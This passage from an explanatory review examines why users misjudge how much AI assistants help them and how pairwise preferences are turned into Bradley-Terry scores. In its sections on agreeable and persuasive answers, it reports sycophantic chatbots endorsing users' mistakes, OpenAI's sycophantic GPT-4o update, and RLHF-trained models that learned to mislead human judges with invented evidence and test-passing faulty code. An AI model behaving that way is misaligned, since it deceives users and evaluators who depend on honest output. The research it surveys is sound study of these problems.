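The finding compares two groups, so it does not show whether the people who wrote the worst code were also the most confident. Participants also judged their own code rather than how much the assistant had helped. It is also uncertain how much assistants harmed security. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than those without one. Both experiments used early assistants, so neither shows how secure AI-assisted code is today.

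Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, asked people to estimate their own test scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, summarises their two preregistered studies, which had 246 and 452 participants. Participants solved logic problems like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the first study, people who used a language model scored about three points above a reference score for the test and overestimated their own scores by about four points.

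If people overestimate their scores with AI by four points, it does not follow that they overestimate the AI's help by that much. Suppose someone scores 13 with AI but believes they scored 17, and would have scored 10 alone but believes they would have scored 14. They are wrong about both scores but right that AI added three points. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, so judging the assistant's contribution requires an estimate of the score without it as well as with it.

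In research on self-assessment, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In these studies, the pattern was much weaker or absent among people using AI. An evaluator therefore can't assume that only unskilled users' estimates need correcting.

People also sometimes underestimate their scores. In an experiment described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. All five groups did better than they had predicted, by an average of 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 to 0.68 in the other four. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants still had some idea of which answers were right. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their confidence in individual answers scored 0.75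 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group that had AI with no further intervention.

### Whether perceived results are more positive across the literature

Reviews can show whether the gap in METR's trial is typical. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) systematically reviewed research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. They found 27 papers that explicitly studied developers' productivity, and sorted 167 results from those papers by whether they favored the assistants.

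| Kind of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
| Objectively measured | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% | 77 |

Perceived results were positive more often than measured results, which were negative about twice as often as perceived ones. The difference is statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because many papers contributed several results, which are not independent of one another.

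The table also mostly compares perceived and measured results from different developers, tasks and tools, and the two often concern different things. For example, measured results include the number of changes that developers submitted to a project, while perceived results include answers to direct questions about productivity. The two rows would still differ even if developers judged their own time perfectly.

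Part of the difference may come from how the reviewers classified the results. They classified a statistical result by whether it was significant, and a survey result by the most common kind of answer. A survey in which 60% of developers say that AI makes them faster would count as positive, but a small trial which finds that AI saves 10% of their time would count as neutral if the result were not statistically significant. Results that papers reported only as a general tendency were positive 81.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for those with a statistical test. Reporting results without a test could therefore make perceived results look better even if the developers' perceptions were accurate.

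Some surveys also give users no clear way to report that AI made them less productive. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking developers whether they agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. This ambiguity can't explain METR's result, because METR told developers what to enter in its survey if AI had slowed them down.

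In papers on productivity, five of the eight results on what developers thought of the tools themselves were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented answers. A developer can apparently distrust an assistant's output and still believe that it saves time.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found the highest productivity figures in self-reports and the lowest in independent measurements. They ranged from a 50% gain reported by Anthropic's staff to a 19% slowdown measured by METR, a gap of about 70 percentage points. The review attributes this gap to the method of measurement alone, because the AI models were of a similar age. That goes too far, since Anthropic's staff and METR's developers were different people doing different work. The review also suggests another explanation, that AI saves time on new code but saves less,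 or even slows developers down, in mature projects. It also misreads METR's later trial, treating an 18% reduction in time among the original developers as another slowdown.

Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians that avoids the problem of comparing different people. The physicians used AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation. Records of their working time showed a modest benefit. Documentation took about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point increase in a physician's use of the scribe. But physicians who perceived a saving were no more likely to have one (odds ratio 0.975, where 1 means no association; the difference from 1 was not statistically significant).

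As a group, the physicians were right that the scribes could save time, but their individual answers did not show who had benefited. This is closer to the example of Ben, whose estimates were right on average but in no useful order. However, when nearly everyone gives the same answer, there are few others to compare them with, and asking whether time fell does not measure how much it fell. Asking physicians how many minutes they had saved might have revealed more.

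Lobentanzer concludes that expectations of AI consistently exceed its benefits in software and medicine. Many of the examples fit this conclusion, but Lobentanzer acknowledges that users in the Copilot trial underestimated how much it helped them. The literature, including the studies by Yu and colleagues, seems to contain more overestimates than underestimates. It is unclear how common each error is, because researchers have mostly studied perceived and measured benefit separately.

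### Why a fixed discount does not work

Correcting users' estimates by a standard amount can make them less accurate. In METR's trial, developers thought that tasks had taken 0.80 times as long with AI, but the measured figure was 1.19, so a correction based on that trial would multiply users' estimates of relative time by about 1.49. If the Copilot users' 35% means time saved, they thought that their task had taken 0.65 times as long. The correction turns this into 0.97, a saving of 3%. The measured saving was 56%, much closer to the users' own estimate.

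Using the Copilot trial to correct METR's estimate fails just as badly. It would raise the developers' estimated time saving from 20% to 46%, when they had lost time. Averaging the two corrections wouldn't help, because there is no way to tell from the estimates alone which correction a new case needs.

More trials might eventually show that the error in users' estimates depends on something an evaluator can observe, such as the type of task or the user's experience. The present literature is a poor basis for discounting estimates this way, because evaluators would need to know the size of the effects. Wittig and colleagues found that researchers have measured even the time to complete a task in so many ways, from timings to agreement with a statement, that they can usually compare only the direction of the effects, not their size.

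These studies show that an evaluator can't take a person's estimate of an assistant's benefit at face value. This holds even for experienced professionals judging their own work and, in METR's trial, for people who had kept a record of their hours. The main comparisons in the METR and Copilot trials are between averages, so some individual developers may have judged the help they received quite accurately, but an evaluator can't tell which ones without a measurement.

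A firm can still work out a correction for its own use. It could randomly assign some tasks to be done with or without the assistant, compare the measured saving with its staff's estimates, and adjust their estimates for similar tasks by the difference. This would work well if their errors were as consistent as Ana's. If they were more like the physicians' errors, the firm could correct the average but would not know which staff were benefiting. It would have to repeat the measurement when it changed the assistant or gave it to people doing different work, because the size and even the direction of the error might change.

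## Why users misjudge the help they receive

Knowing why users misjudge an assistant helps an evaluator predict when users' estimates will be wrong, and in which direction. There are at least five plausible causes. Users don't see how the task would have gone without the assistant, they may mistake ease for speed, and some drawbacks appear only after they have given a rating. They may also report the help they expected rather than the help they got, or overrate answers that agree with them or sound convincing. Several of these causes can affect the same rating, and some have much better evidence than others.

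### The missing counterfactual

A user who estimates how much time an assistant saved has to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and any error in that guess carries over into the estimate. If a programmer fixes a fault in 50 minutes with the assistant and would have needed 60 alone, but thinks she would have needed 90, she will report saving 40 minutes instead of 10, even if she timed her work exactly.

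*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that was designed to study expectations but also shows this kind of mistake. The researchers told participants that an AI would watch them through their webcams and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit their stress levels, but there was no such AI. Each of the 75 people in the final analysis attempted 40 puzzles supposedly with the AI and 40 without it, and predicted their score before each set. For the AI set, they predicted an average of 24.4 correct answers and got about 24.5. For the other set, they predicted about 21 and got 24.3. Their predictions for the AI set were right on average, so nearly all of the imagined benefit came from underestimating how well they would do alone.

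Even after working both with and without the AI, participants rated their performance higher with it, although it had made no difference. Their misjudgment therefore can't be explained only by not knowing how they would have done without the AI. Trying both ways is evidently not enough to correct the belief, though seeing the two scores side by side might be.

Almost no one who uses an assistant knows how they would have done without it, but this alone doesn't explain whether they guess too high or too low. Someone who overrates their own ability will think the assistant saved them less time than it did. That might be why users in the Copilot trial underestimated the time they saved, but the trial did not test this explanation.

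### Ease mistaken for speed

Most people don't time their work, so they may judge how long a task took partly by how hard it felt. An assistant that takes over the tedious parts would then seem to save more time than it does. This would fit METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had saved them time although it had slowed them down.

The best evidence that effort misleads people comes from education and concerns learning rather than time. In a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, undergraduates learned more when they worked on problems themselves in class than when they listened to lectures, but felt that they had learned less. A likely explanation is that struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it, while following a clear lecture feels like progress.

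Other studies suggest that this happens often but not always. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Those figures measure only how much students thought they had learned, but Allen and Baughman (2016) also tested knowledge in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. They randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyse their own data or to hear about the experiment and analyse ready-made data. Among the 39 students who answered the questionnaire, those who had taken part knew more and were more confident, but did not rate the class more highly. Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions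 in Medical School*, however, felt that they had learned more from an active session than from a lecture. This may be because people with several years of university behind them are better at judging their own learning.

An assistant that does the thinking for its user is like the clear lecture, so people who use one to learn may overrate it for the same reason. Ease may also distort estimates of time, but this is less certain. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated both the time and the effort that AI saved them, but this doesn't show that one mistake caused the other.

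People can also believe an assistant helped them without finding the work any easier. In the experiment with 75 people, Kosch and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about effort, frustration and mental demand. Participants reported a slightly higher workload with the sham AI (71.8 against 66.8), though the difference could be due to chance. They still thought they had performed better with it. To test the effect of ease alone, researchers would need two versions of a task that take equally long but differ in effort.

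### Costs that arrive after the rating

Products usually prompt users for a rating just after a piece of work ends, as OpenHands does. By then the user has the code or the draft but may not have found its mistakes. If an assistant saves half an hour today but causes 45 minutes of repairs next week, today's rating will reflect only the time saved. The insecure code in the study by Perry and colleagues is an extreme case, because it could be years before anyone found the weakness.

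Some delayed harms occur outside the task the AI helped with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people on sycophantic AI, meaning AI that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In one of the studies, researchers randomly assigned people to get advice over a period of time from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI. They found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. A rating given after a single chat could not have captured this effect.

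Lost skill is harder to notice because no obvious event reveals it. A programmer who has stopped practising a technique may not learn that she can no longer use it until the assistant is unavailable, and even then she might blame a bad day.

It is unclear how much these delayed drawbacks would change people's ratings. An evaluator could find out by asking the same users to rate the same piece of work at the end of the session and again a month later. The second rating would not necessarily be lower, since some benefits are delayed too. For example, a user might learn something from an assistant's explanation but not need it until weeks later.

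### Expectation

Sham assistants are useful for studying expectation because they do nothing, so any benefit people report must come from somewhere else. In an earlier experiment that analyzed data from 255 people, Kosch and colleagues tested two sham systems for word puzzles. People who believed the puzzles were adapting to their errors expected to do better than a group with no AI, and afterwards thought they had done better. Those who believed an AI was reading their stress levels did not differ clearly from the group with no AI. Neither sham helped people solve more puzzles.

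Participants might simply have repeated what the researchers had told them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* by telling some people that an AI would improve their performance and reduce their stress, and others that it would do the opposite. The 64 participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was, while the AI supposedly adjusted the pace using sensors on their skin. Both groups favoured the AI. Averaged across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it.

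Participants got about 90% of the answers right in both conditions, roughly 180 when they believed the AI was on and 179 when they believed it was off. They underestimated their scores in both conditions, but more so without the AI, as in the word puzzles. They were also slightly faster when they believed the AI was on. Kloft and colleagues attribute the small improvement in speed and accuracy to expectation, but participants got only one or two more answers right, while they believed they had gained nearly 13.

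Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that there was an AI, so the results may understate the effect on people who have no doubts. The finding that people ignore warnings about AI also needs qualification. In an online follow-up, some participants had to answer questions correctly to show they understood the negative description of the AI. They no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, although they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Some of the others may not have read the description carefully.

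A more recent experiment suggests that people's expectations of a product don't always last once they use it. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They described it as a plain mouse, as one with AI that predicted the user's movements, or as one with AI that used a body sensor. On a scale from 1 to 7, students expected their performance to be 3.6 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with either AI version. Their speed and accuracy were nearly identical under all three descriptions, as were their ratings of workload and of their own performance. The differences in usability ratings could have been due to chance.

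The students' comments were more enthusiastic than their ratings. In interviews, most said they had noticed some AI support, and they often described the predictive version as smoother or faster. The feature did not exist, but an evaluator who relied on written reviews would have found praise for it.

Researchers have isolated expectation more clearly than any other cause, but only in short, simple tasks. People who work with a real assistant for months have far more opportunity to change their minds. Still, experience hardly changed people's estimates in the METR and Copilot trials, so expectation may help explain the errors in both.

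If two assistants are labeled "AI" and raise the same expectations, the effect of those expectations should largely cancel out when users compare the two. It won't cancel out if one assistant has a more famous name or if users compare an assistant with working without AI.

### Agreeable and persuasive answers

Some features of an answer can raise its rating without making it more useful. Researchers have studied agreement the most. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people got AI replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a personal conflict. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the model that endorsed their behaviour rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing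 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of endorsing replies 9–15% higher than that of disapproving ones.

It is debatable whether those ratings were mistaken. Refusing to apologise is a bad result only if the user was in the wrong. In two of the experiments, the conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts in the live chats. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, so the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for agreement.

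*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same OpenAI model. Three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be very sycophantic, and the fourth was left unmodified. In automated tests, where a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the very sycophantic one. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, the accuracy-first version received the lowest satisfaction score, 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified one. Extra sycophancy brought no further gain in ratings, perhaps because the unmodified version was already quite sycophantic.

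This is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it first appears. The policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, had no correct answers for an accurate assistant to defend. The instructions may also have changed the assistant's tone, not just how often it disagreed. In a separate study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The people who rated the accuracy-first version lower may therefore not have been overlooking any benefit.

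*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) measured a benefit that users overlooked. In the study, 24 students tried to find the faults in two small machine learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the agreeing one, they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

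The sample was small and results varied widely between students. Each student also used the two chatbots on different programs, so no one saw both handle the same fault. Still, this is the clearest case among these studies of a large difference in benefit that the ratings did not reflect. Students did not rate the agreeing chatbot higher for agreeing, but they did not mark it down for the poor results either. The agreeing chatbot might also hurt students later, since quizzes before and after each task showed that the correcting chatbot improved their mistaken beliefs, while the agreeing one did not clearly do so.

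The problem becomes more serious when developers use ratings to train the assistant. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training, along with several other changes. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse. Because the changes were made at the same time, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the clicks.

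User feedback also did not stop the release. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. These trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, how much people use the model and their choices in side-by-side comparisons. The comparisons offer little protection against sycophancy, because users can prefer a response for agreeing with them as easily as they can give it a thumbs-up for the same reason. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

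*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can widen the gap between approval and quality. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

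People approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the question-answering task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them, so a user would discover the fault only after adopting the program.

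With more time, the judges might have caught more of these mistakes. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval. But one of the question-answering models learned from real votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Approval of its answers rose by 9.4 points, with almost no gain in correctness. Pairwise votes removed any differences in how people use a rating scale, but a convincing argument could still sway the voters.

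### An assistant that leaves its user slower but less tired

Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes to fix a typical bug alone and 70 minutes with an assistant, but is less tired when she uses it, and she gives it five stars. If she gave that rating because she thinks the assistant makes her faster, she is wrong, plausibly because she mistook ease for speed. If she knows she is slower but prefers to have some energy left in the evening, her rating reflects a different benefit.

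A user may give an assistant five stars because she wrongly believes it saved her time, or because she values something else about it. An evaluator can find out which by showing her how long the work actually took and asking her to rate the assistant again. If she drops to two stars, her first rating depended on the false belief. If she stays at five, she values the assistant for something other than speed.

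She could also be wrong about being less tired, since she has to imagine how she would have felt without the assistant. Kosch, Kloft and von Felten and their colleagues all measured workload in their sham experiments, and it is some reassurance that none found that people's belief that they had an AI's help clearly reduced it. Expectation seems to affect what people say about their performance more than what they say about the strain. But workload in a task that takes minutes differs from tiredness after a day's work, and an assistant that praises her might just improve her mood.

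An evaluator could randomly assign a user's repairs to be done with or without the assistant, and after each one ask only how tired she is. The difference between her average answers with and without the assistant would estimate its effect on her tiredness. This would be safer than asking her for a comparison, because she wouldn't have to imagine how tired she would otherwise have been. It would matter little if she is a harsh or generous rater, because she uses the same scale for both. Her expectations could still affect her answers, since she would know when she had the assistant.

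She may also get more done because she is less tired. In a seven-hour day she has time for seven repairs alone or six with the assistant. But if working alone exhausts her after five hours, she will finish only five, while with the assistant she may last the whole day and finish six. A trial that timed single repairs would show that each took ten minutes longer with the assistant, while one that counted repairs per day would show that she completed more with it.

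Her rating is harder to defend if she is using the assistant to learn, because the effort it spares her may be what would have taught her something. As with the students who felt they learned more from lectures, she could be mistaken in thinking the assistant is good for her, even if it does leave her less tired.

If a user knows that an assistant makes her slower and still rates it highly, her rating is best treated as a report of a real benefit. She is entitled to decide that feeling less tired is worth ten extra minutes, although an employer who pays for those minutes may value them differently. An evaluator can't tell from a five-star rating alone whether she knew she was making that trade, so the evaluator should ask about speed and tiredness separately.

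## How side-by-side choices are turned into scores

When a user picks one of two assistants, the choice shows which one they preferred on that task but not by how much. To turn many such choices into a score for each assistant, evaluators need a theory of how people choose. The usual theory goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927).

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each sample makes an impression somewhere on a line from worse to better, and that this impression varies from one occasion to the next. Someone comparing two samples picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. A sample's score is its average impression, so the sample with the higher score usually wins.

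These occasional upsets make it possible to measure how far apart two assistants are. If people always chose the better assistant, its win rate would be 100% whether the difference was small or large. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone noted that when two specimens differ only slightly, only a slight majority of judgements favour the better one. An evaluator can therefore read a win rate of 52% as a small gap and one of 90% as a large gap.

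The size of the gap also depends on how much the impressions vary. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's 1927 papers, gives an example with three specimens that make increasingly variable impressions. The second beats the first 71% of the time, and the third beats the second equally often, but the second gap is one and a half times as large. The simplest version of the law assumes that impressions of every item vary by the same amount. That is doubtful for assistants, since a coding agent that is excellent on some tasks and useless on others will make more variable impressions than a consistent one.

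### The Bradley-Terry model

Most evaluators of AI assistants use a close relative of Thurstone's law, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If assistant *i* has the score b_i and assistant *j* has the score b_j, then

P(i beats j) = exp(b_i) / (exp(b_i) + exp(b_j))

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two assistants' scores matters. The odds that assistant *i* beats assistant *j* are exp(b_i − b_j), where b_i and b_j are their scores, so the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, but the curves are so similar in shape that the two models usually give much the same results.

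Suppose users prefer assistant A to assistant B in 64 of 100 choices. The gap between their scores is ln(64/36) = 0.575. Evaluators often convert such gaps into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Multiplying 0.575 by 400/ln(10), or about 174, gives about 100 Elo points.

Now suppose B also beats a third assistant, C, in 60 of 100 choices, a gap of ln(60/40) = 0.405. Adding the gaps puts A 0.98 above C, so A should beat C about 73% of the time, even though nobody has compared them yet. If voters then do compare them and A wins only 60 of 100, no set of scores can match all three results. The evaluator has to find the scores that fit best:

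1. Start with any scores, such as zero for every assistant.
2. Use the formula to calculate the probability of each choice that the voters made.
3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities.
4. Adjust the scores until no further change increases the total.

This method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the voters' choices most probable. For A, B and C, the best scores predict that A beats B 59 times, A beats C 65 times and B beats C 55 times. The actual counts were 64, 60 and 60. The predictions match each assistant's total wins but miss each match-up by about five. Misses of that size could be chance, but much larger ones would mean that a single score per assistant does not describe the voters' choices. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of measurement in his law "frankly subjective" but valued the law for allowing such checks of consistency.

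The fit works only if the comparisons link all the assistants, directly or through others. If voters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the evaluator could raise A's and B's scores by the same amount, however large, without changing the predictions for either pair. The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows mathematically that, for the same number of choices, comparing items in a long chain (A with B, B with C, and so on) gives less accurate scores than comparing every item with every other or with one common item. If an assistant wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, so evaluators limit how large the scores can get.

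### How many choices it takes

With a hundred choices, the evaluator can be fairly sure that users prefer A but has only a rough idea of how strongly. The standard error of the gap between A and B is √(1/64 + 1/36) = 0.208, so the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.41, or about 71 Elo points. This puts A's lead between 29 and 171 points, which corresponds to a win rate between 54% and 73%.

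Smaller differences take far more data to detect. With *n* choices between two evenly matched assistants, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Telling a 52% win rate, which is a lead of 14 Elo points, from an even one requires a margin of two percentage points, or about 2,400 choices. Even then, an assistant with a true win rate of 52% would produce a clear result only about half the time, because its observed win rate would fall below 52% as often as above it. An 80% chance of a clear result would require about 4,900 choices.

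These calculations also assume that the choices are independent. If 40 people make 60 choices each, the 2,400 choices reflect only 40 people's tastes, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected 4,075 choices from designers, web developers and researchers, who compared websites and apps built by ten AI tools. This was too few to rank all ten tools reliably. The intervals around the scores overlapped for the tools in the middle of the ranking and for the top two, although the first had won 67.5% of its comparisons and the second 57.1%.

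### Scores have no zero

Adding 1,000 to every score leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Assistant A can score 100 points above assistant B even if both produce poor work or leave their users worse off than working alone. Jung and colleagues included no websites by human designers in their comparison, so they caution that their results only rank the tools against each other.

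An evaluator can partly fix this by adding "no assistant" as an option and setting its score to zero. Suppose 55 of 100 users would rather do a task alone than with A. A's score is then ln(45/55) = −0.20. B's score is 0.575 lower, at −0.78, so about 68% of users should prefer working alone to using B. A still beats B by 100 Elo points, but the evaluator now knows that most users would rather work alone than use either one.

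This only partly fixes the problem because the new zero depends on what users believe about working alone. A constant error like Ana's cancels out when users compare two assistants, but not when they compare an assistant with working alone. For example, the developers in METR's 2025 trial would probably have voted for AI even though it had slowed them down. An evaluator could instead show people finished work that someone produced without AI, but the voters wouldn't see how long it took.

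Even with a zero point, the scores measure how consistently people choose one option over another, not benefit in minutes or any other practical unit. If one of two otherwise identical assistants makes a spelling mistake in each answer and everyone notices, the other may win nearly every vote and lead by hundreds of points.

### Ties, circular preferences and opposed tastes

People often see no difference between two outputs, but the basic formula does not account for ties. Jung and colleagues did not allow ties, so their experts had to pick a side even when they were indifferent. If an evaluator does allow ties, the scores depend on how they are counted. Suppose 32 of 100 users prefer A, 8 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 80% and a lead of 241 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 62% and a lead of 85 points. Both figures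 are correct, but the first describes only users who have a preference. Some extensions of the model give ties their own probability, so the evaluator does not have to choose between these two methods. A tie still doesn't show whether the user thought both answers were good or both useless, unless the evaluator offers those as separate options.

The formula also can't represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. These can arise even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Imagine three equally large groups of users:

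| Group | Cares most about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | A | B | C |
| 2 | Brevity | B | C | A |
| 3 | Ease of checking | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are equal for all three assistants, so they predict an even split in every comparison, but the real split is two to one. The evaluator would notice this error only by comparing the predicted win rates with the real ones.

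With just two assistants, there is no such warning sign. If A wins 64 of 100 choices, every user may lean slightly towards A and choose it on about 64% of tasks. But it may also be that 64 users always prefer A's short answers and the other 36 always prefer B's long ones. The scores are identical, but in the second case a firm whose staff have the same mix of tastes will leave more than a third of them with the assistant they like less if it gives everyone A. If most of the staff share the minority's taste, A will be the wrong choice for most of them. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by having the same people choose repeatedly on different tasks, and can then fit separate scores for groups with different tastes.

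### Whether people compare more reliably than they rate

Ratings can seem at least as informative as comparisons, because anyone who rates two outputs also ranks them, unless they tie, and shows how far apart they are. An evaluator could convert the ratings into choices, and the conversion cannot add information.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this assumes people make the same errors in both formats. They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give a number for each item or to choose the larger or better item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into choices and compared the error rates. The results below are from the fuller 2015 version, which revised some of the figures.

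| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
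| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. Some of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, since one choice covers two items while raters had to give each item a number. The accuracy differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The clearest gains were for circles and piano notes, which have little in common with judging an assistant. Taglines are probably the closest to an assistant's output, and they were the one task in which comparing was slightly less accurate. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers.

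A choice between two options still carries less information than an accurate number, so a lower error rate doesn't settle which format gives better scores. To answer this, Shah and colleagues analysed a case in which people give *n* answers about *d* items. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of σ_r, the average squared error of the final scores is

σ_r² × d/n

For comparisons, the error is also proportional to *d/n*, multiplied by the squared noise in the comparisons and a factor that does not depend on *n* or *d*. The ratio *d/n* therefore cancels out between the two formats, and comparisons are better whenever their noise per answer is low enough. Collecting more data improves both formats at the same rate, so it doesn't change which one is better.

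In the 2014 paper, the upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower limit, so the theory alone can't show whether comparisons or ratings work better in most real cases. Shah and colleagues suggest first trying both formats on a few items with known answers. Their theory also assumes that rating errors are random and that no rater is consistently harsh or lenient, which makes ratings look better than they would in practice.

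*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) tested pairwise choices and ratings on something closer to an assistant, animated characters that gesture as they speak. The final analysis included 100 people, who each judged ten pairs of videos in both formats. In one format they chose the more human-like video or marked the two as equal, and in the other they rated each video from 1 to 5. Comparing took an average of 25 seconds per pair and rating took 31, but people could play both videos at once only when comparing, which may explain some of the difference.

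People also agreed with one another more when comparing videos than when rating them. The average judgement of 12 people had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between individuals was poor in both formats, with a kappa of 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. The two formats ranked the videos in a similar but far from identical order, with a rank correlation of about 0.45, but they led to the same conclusions about the models that generated the gestures.

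Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend ratings for studies of more than three systems, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four systems to 45 for ten. The number of pairs matters less if the evaluator fits Bradley-Terry scores, which don't require comparing every pair. They also recommend keeping ratings because a poor system can easily beat a very poor one, and this problem is harder to solve.

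High agreement among voters doesn't show that they are right, since they may all be swayed by the same confident tone. It also doesn't show that ratings and pairwise choices measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. Thirteen people rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better answer of each pair or called them equal. The ratings and choices gave different results for about 59% of the pairs.

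The ratings favoured one answer and the choices the other in only 14% of pairs. In the remaining conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The ratings and choices also came from different people, and people disagree even when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the pooled choices of three others, counting half a point if only one side said "equal", agreement was just 62.7%. Scored in the same way, the ratings and the choices agree 63% of the time. Pooled ratings and pooled choices should agree more often than one person does with a group, so the format probably has some effect, but it may well be modest.

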